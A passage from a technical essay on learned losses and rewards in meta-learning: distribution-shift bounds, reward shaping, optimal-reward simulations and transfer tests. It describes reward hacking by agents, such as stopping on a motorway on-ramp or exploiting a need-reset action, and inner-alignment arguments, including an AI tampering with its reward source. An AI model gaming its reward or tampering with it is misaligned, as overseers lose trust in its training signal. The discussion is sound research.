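Σ_t q(t) · (1 − S(φ, t)) ≤ c · Σ_t p(t) · (1 − S(φ, t))

because each term on the left is at most c times the matching term on the right. The average shortfall grows at most c-fold.

For example, suppose a loss trains perfect models on 99% of the meta-training tasks and fails totally on the other 1%. Its average shortfall is 0.01. If half of the deployment tasks are the kind it fails on, then c = 0.5/0.01 = 50 and the bound on the shortfall is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. The actual shortfall is also 0.5, so no tighter bound is possible without knowing more about the loss.

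Total variation gives nearly the same bound here, since the distance is 0.49. In other cases the two bounds differ widely. If the models had failed only slightly on the rare tasks, with an average shortfall of 0.0001, the c-fold bound on the deployment shortfall would be 0.005, while the total variation bound would still be 0.49. But if a task's weight rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, c is 10,000 and the c-fold bound is usually useless, although the total variation distance is only about 0.01.

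To use either bound, designers have to know something about q. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) prove a similar bound for a classifier. Its error on new data is at most its error on the old data, plus twice the total variation distance, plus a term for cases where the right answer has changed. They point out that nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They also consider it too strict, because it counts differences that would not affect any classifier of the relevant kind. They instead measure the shift by how well a trained classifier can tell old examples from new ones. For learned losses, this would require a good-sized collection of deployment tasks.

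The alternative also adds a term, the combined error of the best single classifier for both old and new data. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) describes this term as widely recognised to be loose and impossible to estimate, and proposes a different measure of how the right answers change, one that can be estimated from samples. The factor c is no easier to estimate, because useful estimates of such weight ratios need prohibitively large samples, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports.

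### Tasks outside the meta-training distribution

If q includes a task to which p gives no weight, no finite c exists. If such tasks make up a share w of deployment, they can contribute anything from 0 to w to J_q(φ), and without further assumptions, no meta-training score narrows that range. The blue-door mazes are the extreme case, w = 1, where two losses with the same perfect J_p have J_q values of 0 and 1.

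Research on domain adaptation, which studies models trained on one kind of data and used on another, reaches the same conclusion. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) starts from the observation that success depends on similarities between the two distributions, and examines which assumptions about them are needed. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) assumes that the new data lie mostly where old data also occur. *Min-Max Bilevel Multi-objective Optimization with Applications in Machine Learning* (2022) proves a bound for unseen tasks in two-level problems, but assumes that those tasks resemble the old ones, because otherwise "there is no reason to expect good generalization in the first place."

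To make "resemble" precise, we can choose a distance between tasks and assume that S(φ, t) changes by at most K for each unit of distance. The Wasserstein distance W(p, q) is the smallest average distance that tasks must move to turn p into q. J then differs between p and q by at most K · W(p, q), even if they have no task in common.

*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound with a term of this kind for in-context learning, in which a language model adapts to a new task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Pretraining on many tasks serves as meta-training. When the tasks at inference come from a different distribution than the pretraining tasks, the bound gains a term that depends on the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

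For a learned loss, the assumption may be badly wrong. A maze with a blue door and a red key is close to a maze with a red door by most measures, but the score falls from 1 to 0. With the toy loss φ(3 − θ)² and φ = 5, each training step multiplies the model's error by 1 − 10α, where α is the learning rate. At α = 0.19 the factor is −0.9 and the error shrinks towards zero, but at α = 0.21 it is −1.1 and the error grows without limit. Over a long run, a change of 0.02 in the learning rate can therefore turn a nearly perfect model into a useless one, so K would have to be so large that the bound would allow almost any result.

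### Finitely many tasks

A search does not even know J_p(φ) exactly. It has the average score Ĵ(φ) on the n tasks it used. If these are independent draws from p, and someone fixed the loss before drawing them, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading average:

Pr(|Ĵ(φ) − J_p(φ)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is about 0.18 for 57 tasks and 0.13 for 103. Researchers meta-trained DiscoRL on two sets of environments of these sizes, but people chose those environments instead of drawing them independently from a distribution, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. An accuracy of ±0.01 would take more than 18,000 tasks. The formula also assumes that each task's score does not depend on the random starting weights, or that researchers draw new starting weights for each task.

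Meta-training can miss rare failures. If a type of task occurs with 1% probability, a sample of 57 tasks has a 56% chance (0.99⁵⁷) of not including it, and a sample of 103 tasks has a 36% chance. The loss from the earlier example, which fails on 1% of tasks, would therefore often show no failures in meta-training but have a shortfall of 0.5 in deployment.

All this applies to a loss that someone fixed in advance. A search instead tries many losses on the same tasks and keeps one because it scored well, so part of the winner's score is usually luck. Suppose that each of 100 candidates trains perfect models on a random half of all tasks and useless models on the rest. Every candidate then has a J_p of 0.5, but the best of them on 57 tasks will typically score about 0.67.

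A safe guarantee has to hold for all candidates at once. With 100 candidates, we can allow each a hundredth of the 5% chance of error, which widens the margins to about ±0.27 for 57 tasks and ±0.20 for 103. If every average is within ε of its true value, the winner is at most 2ε worse than the best candidate, because the winner's average may be up to ε too good and the best candidate's up to ε too bad. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) gives this argument for ordinary training, where an algorithm picks a model by its average loss on a sample. It also shows that the argument can be too pessimistic, and proves faster rates for some losses.

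The guarantee depends on how many losses the search could have chosen. When GPT-4 proposes about 100 losses and sees each score before its next proposal, different scores would have led to different proposals, so the count must include more than those 100. The count is much larger for a neural-network loss. The one in the basic ML³ experiments has roughly 1,700 weights. If each weight takes 16 bits, there are about 2²⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible losses, and guaranteeing a margin of ±0.1 for all of them would take nearly a million independent tasks. That figure is far too pessimistic as a prediction, because many of these networks behave alike and a search visits few of them, but this kind of counting still gives no useful guarantee for flexible losses. It is simpler to draw new tasks from p after the search and score only the chosen loss on them. Hoeffding's inequality then applies again, though the guarantee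 still covers only tasks drawn from p.

### Published bounds for meta-learning

Theorists have studied these questions since 2000, when Baxter introduced the idea of an environment of tasks, as *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (2025) recounts. *Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025) states the usual assumption that the observed tasks and all future ones are drawn independently from the same distribution, so q equals p in the notation used here. Most guarantees for meta-learning therefore do not cover the distribution shift that matters most for a frozen loss.

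Within that assumption, Zakerinia, Behjati and Lampert (2024), in *More Flexible PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning by Learning Learning Algorithms*, prove perhaps the most relevant bound. It covers any procedure that chooses a learning algorithm for future tasks, and training on a fixed learned loss is a learning algorithm in this sense. The search has to end with a probability distribution ρ over candidates. The designers fix another distribution, π, before they see any of the tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ,

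future error ≤ observed error + √[(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(4√n/δ)) / 2n] + a term for finite data within tasks

KL(ρ‖π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the search moved from where it began. It weakens the guarantee to account for choosing a loss on the same tasks that provide the evidence. If the search picks one of 100 candidates that were equally likely at the start, KL is ln 100, and at 95% confidence the square root is about 0.31 for 57 tasks and 0.23 for 103. These numbers are slightly worse than those from the simple count, but the theorem also works for infinite families of losses, and the penalty is smaller when the search stays close to its starting point. Zakerinia and colleagues note that the square-root term shrinks only with the number of tasks. More data from the same tasks does not help a researcher predict which tasks will come next.

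*Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) reviews several families of bounds and notes that the ones that, like the simple count, must hold for every candidate tend to be loose for deep learning.

A smaller group of papers allows the tasks to change. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (2020) splits the gap between observed and future performance into two parts. One part comes from having few tasks and from the shift between environments, and the other from having little data within each task. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2025) gives a bound with a separate term for the shift, √(2σ²D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training and deployment distributions and σ describes how widely the losses spread. For scores between 0 and 1 we can take σ = 1/2, so the term becomes √(D/2),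 which by Pinsker's inequality is never smaller than the total variation distance. This term does not shrink as tasks and data accumulate, unlike the others in the bound.

For reinforcement learning, Liu splits the divergence into changes in the starting states, in how the environment responds to actions, and in the rewards. The last two add up over nearly every step of an episode, so the same small change per step weakens the guarantee more in longer episodes.

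D is infinite if meta-training includes tasks that never occur in deployment. This is a problem because people often meta-train on a broad range of tasks to do well on a narrower range. Liu derives a separate bound for this case, which suggests that adding tasks only weakly related to the target helps little and can even weaken the guarantee. The c-fold bound gives a simple reason. If the deployment tasks make up a tenth of meta-training and keep their relative frequencies, c is 10. If unrelated tasks dilute them to a hundredth, c is 100. The same average shortfall in meta-training then allows a shortfall ten times as large in deployment, so added variety helps only if it covers the ways in which deployment may differ.

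Fallah and colleagues study one task that was not in training. Their bound on the change in performance grows with the total variation distance between the new task's data and the training tasks' data. If designers know in advance which training tasks the new one will resemble, they can lower the bound by giving those tasks more weight. The proof concerns learned starting weights and assumes strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have a single minimum. Neural networks and many learned losses do not satisfy this assumption.

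### Signals whose guarantees hold across distributions

Some hand-designed training signals have guarantees that do not mention a distribution of tasks at all. The best-known example in reinforcement learning concerns shaping rewards, the extra rewards that guide an agent while it learns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which of these leave the best behaviour unchanged. Their answer is to give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to pay the agent for each change in potential:

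F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode these payments cancel one another. The potential that the agent gains on arriving in a state is exactly what it gives up on leaving, and if the final state has zero potential, the discounted total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This is the same whatever the agent does, so the shaping cannot change which behaviour earns the most.

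Without this form, a shaping reward can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) cites an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each step has a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal adds 3. A step forward and a step back then total 1, so the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating them forever. With a potential, the step back also subtracts 3, and the two steps total −2.

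The theorem holds for every environment, every original reward and every Φ. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse behaviour optimal in some environment. A search could therefore learn Φ and leave the original reward in place. Under new conditions, a bad Φ might slow learning so much that the agent achieves nothing, but it could not make a different goal optimal. This rules out goal failure for an agent that learns well, but not learning failure. The maze loss has no such guarantee, because its colour term rewards the agent for ending at a red object without ever cancelling that reward.

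Classification has a guarantee of the same kind. Suppose the right answer y is +1 or −1 and the model outputs a number f whose sign is its answer. The product m = yf is positive when the answer is right. Engineers replace the error rate with a smooth loss ℓ(m), such as the exponential loss, e^(−m). Bartlett and colleagues call ℓ classification-calibrated if, for any input where one answer is more likely than the other, every output that is zero or has the sign of the less likely answer has an expected loss above the minimum. They prove that, for calibrated losses, models whose average loss approaches the minimum also approach the lowest possible error rate, whatever the distribution of the data.

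For a convex ℓ, one whose slope never decreases, the test is whether ℓ has a derivative at m = 0 and that derivative is negative. The exponential loss passes. A similar loss, e^(−2m) for m ≤ 0 and e^(−m) for m > 0, fails because it has a kink at zero. If the probability of the answer +1 is 40%, the expected value of this second loss is lowest at f = 0, so minimising it selects neither answer.

The theorem also quantifies the guarantee for a given loss. If the average exponential loss is within 0.02 of its minimum, the error rate is within about 0.20 of the best possible. The same gap in the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), guarantees an error rate within 0.02 of the best.

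This guarantee still holds when the data changes because calibration is a property of the formula, which can be checked with calculus without running any tasks. But it applies only to minimising the loss over all possible functions under a given distribution. It does not ensure that a model trained on one distribution will work on another, or that training will find the minimum. Real models also cannot represent every function, and *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* (Zhang and Agarwal, 2020) discusses follow-up work suggesting that calibration can be of limited value when the class of models is restricted.

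Both theorems apply whether or not a person wrote the signal. A search over convex formulas in m could discard every candidate that fails the derivative test, and the rest would all be calibrated. Mirror learning does something similar for rules that update an agent's behaviour. The search can no longer find losses outside the safe family, but the designers know something about the learned loss that they could not have established from any number of meta-training tasks.

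### Low error and low regret

A learned reward can predict the true reward accurately and still be unsafe to optimise. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) relates a reward model's average error on a fixed data distribution to the regret of an agent trained with that model, meaning how much less true reward the agent gets than the best possible behaviour would. The paper proves that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can produce an agent with high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises the agent for straying from a reference behaviour, as is common for chat assistants.

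The reason is that training changes how often the agent takes each action. Suppose a reward model is wrong about only one action, which makes up 0.1% of the data. The model predicts a reward of 1 for it, but the true reward is 0. All other actions earn at most 0.9, and the model predicts their rewards correctly, so its average error is 0.001. An agent that maximises the predicted reward always takes the bad action and earns nothing. The c-fold bound applies here too, with actions in place of tasks and c = 1,000.

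*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a guarantee that takes this shift into account. It assumes the learned reward correlates with the true reward under some base behaviour, and proves a lower bound on the improvement in true reward that depends on how far the trained agent departs from that behaviour. In one of its driving examples, the agent gets a high predicted reward by stopping indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, which human drivers rarely do. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes the resulting method, which penalises departures from the base behaviour more strongly when the correlation is weaker.

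A learned loss avoids part of this problem because the search scores the loss by the models it trains, not by its predictions. If training with a loss leads agents onto on-ramps in the meta-training tasks, that loss gets a low score and the search tries other losses.

This protection covers only the training length used in the search. If each inner loop ran for 1,000 steps, the score reflects any flaw in the loss that an agent can exploit within 1,000 steps. Training for 100,000 steps may then give an agent time to find a flaw that no agent found during the search. A longer run on a familiar task can therefore cause the same kind of failure that Fluri and colleagues describe.

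## Simulated searches for reward functions and the comparison with evolution

The bounds in the previous section allow a learned loss to fail completely outside its meta-training distribution, but they do not explain why a search would pick such a loss. Small simulations can help, because researchers can try thousands of rewards in a world of 36 squares and see why one did best. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) ran the best-known searches of this kind in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. They wanted to know why animals enjoy activities, such as play, that do not directly help them survive or reproduce. In their simulations, a computer search took the place of natural selection.

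### The optimal reward

The framework has four parts. The agent A is a learning algorithm with all its settings except the reward. R_A is a set of reward functions that A could learn from. P is a probability distribution over environments. The fitness function F scores a whole lifetime h, for example by counting the meals the agent ate. Singh, Lewis and colleagues put the definition in one line in a follow-up article, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*:

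r* = arg max_{r ∈ R_A} 𝔼_{e∼P} 𝔼_{h∼⟨A(r), e⟩} [F(h)]

To score a reward r, we draw an environment e from P, let A learn from r in e for one lifetime, and compute the fitness F of that lifetime. The optimal reward r* has the highest average score. F is the meta-objective, r is the learned loss, the lifetime is the inner loop, and P and A together make up the meta-training distribution. The average score is the J_p(φ) of the previous section, apart from scale.

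One candidate in R_A is the fitness-based reward, which credits the agent for exactly what fitness measures. Singh and colleagues point out that the optimal reward can never do worse than this candidate, because otherwise the search would have selected the fitness-based reward. This guarantee holds only for the agent and environments used in the search.

A different reward can do better than the fitness-based one if it speeds up learning. With unlimited time, the learning algorithm in these experiments would find the fittest behaviour from the fitness-based reward alone. But the agents' lives are too short for that, and their fitness includes everything that happens while they are still learning.

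### The Hungry-Thirsty experiment

The first world in the 2009 paper is a six-by-six grid with internal walls. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and these corners change only between lifetimes. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step and adds one to its fitness. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, but the agent's attempts to eat fail while it is thirsty.

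The agent uses Q-learning. It keeps a table that estimates, for each action in each state, how much reward will follow, and it usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Each agent starts with estimates close to zero and lives for 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, so a candidate consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1. They tried 3,240 candidates, scoring each at the learning rate and exploration rate that suited it best. The winner was:

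| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward is 0.04 lower per step when the agent is thirsty, although thirst does not count toward fitness.

The thirst penalty helps because drinking immediately improves the agent's reward, so the agent can learn to drink before it learns the rest of the chain. An agent rewarded only for eating gets no sign that drinking was useful until its first meal, and to reach that meal it has to drink, cross the grid and eat before it becomes thirsty again, about ten steps later on average. The negative rewards probably help too. If the agent's estimates start near zero, every action it tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to untried ones. Singh and colleagues suggest that the simplest fitness-based reward,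 which gives zero for hunger, did very poorly because it lacks this effect.

Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, but only penalties close to 0.04 worked well, and 0.04 worked best. Some rewards kept agents free of thirst for much longer than the winner did, but those agents ate too little. The search counted meals, so it could reject these rewards. The value of 0.04 therefore reflects the distances, the rate of thirst and the plentiful food in this particular grid. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) cites earlier evidence that practitioners also struggle to design good rewards for this problem, and uses a modified version of it to test how well they choose between rewards.

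### The same reward in a different world

The following case is hypothetical but uses the published values. Suppose thirst no longer prevents eating, and food now appears in its corner with probability p on each step. Fitness is still the number of meals eaten. The fittest agent would wait in that corner for its whole life and never drink.

An agent that waits there thirsty gets 1.0 when it eats and −0.05 when it does not. Its average reward per step is

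p · 1.0 + (1 − p) · (−0.05) = 1.05p − 0.05

An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty, and gets about −0.01 per step. Waiting for food earns the same when 1.05p = 0.04, or p ≈ 0.038. If food is scarcer than this, staying at the water earns more of the learned reward, even though its fitness is zero. At p = 0.02, for example, waiting for food earns −0.029 per step, but would yield about 1,500 units of fitness over 75,000 steps.

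The exact threshold depends on how often the agent is thirsty at the water. If it is thirsty there on a tenth of the steps, staying earns 0.9 · (−0.01) + 0.1 · (−0.05) = −0.014 per step, and the threshold falls to about 0.034. Walking back and forth does not help the agent at p = 0.02 either, because the corners are at least five moves apart and the agent loses more reward on the thirsty walk back to the water than it gains from the occasional meal.

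This is a goal failure, because the agent competently avoids thirst but starves. Any fitness-based reward would favour the food at every p above zero, since it gives the most reward for eating and none for drinking. In the original world, however, the best fitness-based reward performed worse than the reward that fails here.

A potential-based shaping reward for drinking would also have avoided the failure, because the agent would have lost that reward again when thirst returned. But Singh and colleagues argue that such rewards are of limited use to agents that cannot reach the best behaviour. These agents may need a reward that changes which behaviour is best. In the illustration, being able to change this also makes it possible for the reward to favour the wrong corner.

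### Rewards for play and exploration

The second world in the 2009 paper has two boxes in place of food and water. A closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent opens the box and eats on the next step, while the box is half-open. An open box closes with a probability of 0.1 per step. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions that depended on hunger and the state of the boxes. In one condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half.

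The best reward in the second condition gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent gained by opening boxes even when they were empty. It did this for the first half of its life, while its fitness stayed at zero. When food appeared, it was ready to eat immediately, while agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food. If the food had never come, the same behaviour would have been a goal failure, and someone who watched only the first 10,000 steps could not tell which case they were seeing.

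The winning agents also ran between the two boxes, because in most of the environments this produced more food than waiting at one. This result also depended on a detail of the world, the closing probability, which Singh and colleagues had chosen so that a box stayed open for ten steps on average, slightly longer than the average trip between boxes. If boxes closed much faster, waiting at one would be better, but the learned reward would still give 0.5 for a meal with both boxes open and only 0.3 with one open.

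The follow-up article adds an experiment in which a bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. After each meal, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird cannot see it from a distance. Fitness is the number of worms eaten. When only eating was rewarded, the bird's planning got stuck and it ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 for a bird that moved at random. With the best reward the search found, the bird ate 408.7. That reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and gave a much larger weight, 0.989, to taking actions that the bird had not taken recently in the same place, which made it search the corridors systematically.

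### Better agents need different rewards

The variety bonus made up for the bird's inability to remember which corridors it had already checked. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that rewards that differ from the designer's goal generally make up for a weakness in the agent. They tested the idea with a bird that could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best mix of rewards for eating and variety.

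At depth 0, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. At depths of 8 or more, it could plan a route to the worm from anywhere, and the plain reward for eating was already optimal. At depths in between, the searched rewards helped a lot. In some cases, a bird with a searched reward did at least as well as one that planned two steps further ahead with the plain reward.

A more capable agent therefore counts as a distribution shift. A reward that helps a bird with a planning depth of 3 can at best match the plain reward at depth 8, and it may do worse by sending the bird down empty corridors. Sorg, Singh and Lewis tuned the reward separately at each depth, so they did not measure how much a better planner would lose by keeping the weaker planner's reward.

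*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) comes closer to measuring this, using agents with different lifespans. In the thesis's Fish-or-Bait world, an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm across the grid without eating it and use it to catch a fish, worth 1.0. Eating worms is easy to learn. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps, and the agent then needs more time to make up for the worms it missed.

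Sorg searched for the best reward separately for each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favoured eating worms and penalised eating fish, the reverse of the designer's ranking. For a lifetime of 26,000 steps, the signs switched. Sorg then compared an agent that used the 25,000-step reward with one that used the 26,000-step reward. The first quickly learned to eat worms and kept eating them at a constant rate. The second started slowly, learned to fish and overtook the first by step 26,000. To catch up in the roughly 14,000 steps after it learned to fish, it must have earned nearly twice as much per step as the first.

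Here a longer life is enough to cause a goal failure. The best available reward for short lives keeps an agent on worms even when it lives long enough to do better. The switching point also moved when Sorg changed how often the agent acted at random. More random actions make it harder to carry a worm without eating it, so the best reward still favoured worms at longer lifetimes.

Some rewards also worked in an environment they had not been tuned for. Sorg and colleagues searched for rewards in two other foraging worlds, one with a dark room where the agent could not tell its location and one with a fan that blew it away from the food. In the windy world, the reward tuned for the dark room earned 0.0782 per step, compared with 0.0806 for the reward tuned for the wind and 0.0335 for the plain reward. Transfer in the other direction worked just as well. Both rewards penalised the agent for visiting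 places where its predictions were poor, which were the places to avoid in both worlds. They might do less well if the food were somewhere the agent found hard to predict. But the result suggests a reward tied to the agent's weaknesses can transfer between environments better than one tied to particular objects, as long as the agent keeps those weaknesses.

### An action that the search never tried

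The early experiments used simple agents that looked up values in tables or planned in tiny worlds. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for rewards for neural-network agents that have to find keys and open doors in small grid worlds. Each candidate reward gave the agent four needs, which it could satisfy by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or opening or closing a door. The agent received the task reward plus a bonus for reducing its needs. The search adjusted the strength of each need, how much an event relieved it, and how fast it returned. It scored each candidate by the agents' average success rate over all of training on two tasks.

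The reward that Metoyer selected with an evolutionary search transferred to a third task, where agents trained with it had an average success rate of 0.457, compared with 0.004 for agents trained on the task reward alone. A hand-written reward reached 0.768, but Metoyer had built into it which key and door events mattered on that task.

Metoyer then trained new agents on one of the search's own tasks, with one change. An action that had done nothing now set all four needs to zero. Average success fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents achieved with no learned reward. Metoyer had predicted the collapse because the formula would give the maximum possible bonus for using the reset at the start of an episode.

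The agents collected almost all of this bonus, an average of 0.637 out of a possible 0.640, so they scored higher on the learned reward than before. But near the end of training, they used the reset on only 7.9% of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random would, and their actions were still close to random. Most likely, the reset used up the bonus and left little to guide the agents towards the key and the door. The case therefore looks closer to a learning failure than to the single-minded pursuit of a wrong goal, although the score on the learned reward alone would have suggested success.

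The agents received the task reward throughout, but it did not prevent the collapse. The search could not have prevented it either. The reset did not exist during the search, so no candidate lost points for encouraging its use. The test covers one searched reward on one task, and the agents could use the reset without penalty.

### Natural evolution as a case

Evolution is a similar search on a far larger scale. Natural selection favours genes according to their effects on reproduction, so fitness corresponds to the meta-objective. Genes build systems that make sweetness pleasant and injury painful, and these inherited rewards correspond to the learned loss. Learning during an animal's life corresponds to the inner loop.

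The economists Samuelson and Swinkels explained why evolution would not make animals want only descendants. In their argument, quoted by Singh and colleagues, that goal would work best for an agent that fully understood the world, but an agent with less knowledge does better if it also values intermediate steps such as eating and sex. Many people, for example, still fear a snake after learning that it is harmless. Sorg suggests that this fear compensates for a limited ability to tell snakes apart, since a person who learns by experience which ones are dangerous may be killed. By the same reasoning, people with a field guide or a zookeeper at hand are more capable agents whose reward is still tuned for less capable ones.

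Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated evolution and learning together. Their organisms inherited one network that evaluated how good a situation was and another that chose actions. The evaluation network stayed fixed for life, and its evaluations were used to train the action network. The organisms had to find food and avoid predators, and those that gathered enough energy reproduced. Populations that combined evolution and learning survived better than populations with only one of the two, although Ackley and Littman reported no statistical tests of the difference.

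They followed one successful population far beyond the original time limit, until it died out. They explained part of its history by an effect they called shielding. If organisms inherit good behaviour, they do well even if they also inherit bad judgements, so selection does little to keep the judgements accurate. A search for a loss could have the same problem if it also tunes the model's starting weights. When the starting weights already solve the meta-training tasks, the scores contain little information about whether the loss would teach a new model anything useful.

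The usual evidence from humans is that inherited rewards no longer match fitness in modern conditions. A taste for sugar was useful when ripe fruit was scarce but can now make people ill, and people enjoy sex even when contraception prevents reproduction. The extent of the mismatch is less clear. There are more than eight billion people, so these rewards served reproduction well for a long time, though birth rates in many rich countries are now too low to maintain the population.

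Evolution also lacks some important features as an example of a meta-objective. Nobody chose fitness as a goal, so there is no gap between what a designer wanted and what the search measured. The search is also still running, although genes change so slowly compared with technology that inherited rewards are practically fixed over a few generations. We can observe only one history, with no control group. Hubinger and colleagues, who used evolution to introduce mesa-optimization, warned that the real situation is more complicated than their account. They did not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny and offered it mainly as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof.

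Human goals are two steps away from fitness, which complicates the comparison with evolution. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, divides the brain into a part that computes innate rewards, which the genes largely specify, and a much larger part that learns during life. The learning part forms goals, such as getting out of debt, that innate rewards influence but do not determine. In Byrnes's preferred comparison, the genome corresponds to the code that AI programmers write, including the reward function. Inner alignment then concerns the gap between innate reward and a person's goals, whereas in Hubinger and colleagues' comparison it concerns the gap between fitness and those goals.

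Someone who eats too much sugar is following an innate reward that no longer matches fitness, which is an example of the search gap. Someone who diets despite the craving has a goal that differs from the innate reward, which is an example of the training gap. The training gap can make up for the search gap. For example, a person who refuses to try an addictive drug, knowing how rewarding it would be, departs from the innate reward and is usually better off in terms of fitness too. Byrnes similarly argues that perfect agreement between an AI system's goals and its reward is not always desirable, because a system that predicted its rewards perfectly and cared only about them would want to tamper with their source.

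Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that evolution provides little evidence about how AI training will go. Evolution acts on genes, which set up a learning process, while ordinary AI training changes the model itself. The better analogy for ordinary training is therefore how the rewards people receive during life shape their values. Pope also objects to treating modern humans as ancestral humans in a new environment. Each person learns from scratch in the modern world, and people like ice cream because eating it rewarded them, not because they misapply a goal learned on the savannah.

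These are strong objections to using evolution as evidence about ordinary training, but they make evolution a better comparison for learned losses, which also come from a separate outer search and are used to train new models from scratch. The ice cream eater is in the same position as the maze agent that learned to fetch the red key.

Pope also listed three conditions for repeating the way human abilities outran evolution's control. Developers would have to build an inner learner whose loss did not include their goals, give it vastly more optimization than the outer process had, and let it run without supervision from that process. Reward-free losses such as those in *Evolved Policy Gradients* come close to meeting the first condition. The second does not hold during meta-training, because the outer loop revises the loss after every inner run or even every few steps, while evolution makes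 changes only once a generation. The second condition becomes more plausible if engineers later train much larger models for much longer on the finished loss. The third holds for any frozen loss once engineers stop computing the meta-objective.

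## Transfer tests of learned losses under new tasks, models and training lengths

To test how well a learned loss transfers, researchers freeze it and change the tasks, the model or the length of training. They then train new models with the frozen loss and compute the meta-objective on the results.

A transfer test can reveal a goal failure only if the new conditions separate the goal from something that correlated with it during the search, and if researchers examine the trained models' behavior as well as their scores. Most published tests measured only whether the loss still trains good models.

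### Evolved Policy Gradients

The most varied tests are still those in *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018). Its agents are simulated robots, such as a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant", and a small neural network called the policy chooses their movements. The learned loss is another network, which takes in the agent's last 512 or 1,024 steps, including its observations, its actions, and the probabilities its policy gave to possible actions.

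The outer loop is an evolution strategy that runs for 5,000 rounds, with 64 noisy copies of the loss in each. Four new agents train on each copy, in environments with randomly drawn features such as gravity, friction or goal position. The strategy ranks the copies by their agents' average return over three episodes at the end of training. For the first 500 rounds, the agents also train on a hand-written loss, whose share gradually falls to zero.

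Because only the final return counts, a learned loss can make agents perform poorly at first if that improves their final return. In one environment, the reward favours hopping either forwards or backwards. Agents trained on the learned loss tried both directions before settling on the right one. Most agents trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard hand-written method, stopped improving.

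In test environments from the meta-training distribution, the learned loss trained agents faster than PPO and to higher returns. The hopper, walker and reaching agents did this without any reward information in their updates. The comparison somewhat favours the learned loss, because the agents updated after every 32 to 128 steps and PPO performs poorly with so little data per update.

Houthooft and colleagues also compared the gradients of the learned loss with those of PPO. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated, was about 0.5. The two losses therefore often pushed the policy's weights in different directions. The learned loss produced higher final returns in familiar environments, but we can't infer from the correlation alone which loss would work better in others.

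The best-known transfer test changed the task by moving the ants' goals from the right of the starting point, where they had all been in meta-training, to the left. New ants trained on the frozen loss quickly learned to reach the left-hand goals. Houthooft and colleagues compared them with two methods that meta-learn the policy itself. RL² trains a policy with a memory that adapts as it acts, and MAML learns starting weights from which a few ordinary gradient steps should be enough. The RL² ant walked to the right, though more slowly than usual. The MAML ant also walked to the right after one gradient step. After ten steps it did better than RL², but it learned far more slowly than the ants with the learned loss.

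The loss transferred successfully, and this test could have detected a goal failure, because an ant that walks well in the wrong direction is easy to recognise. The two comparison methods produced such ants. Both methods' failures are goal failures of trained policies, so they belong to the training gap.

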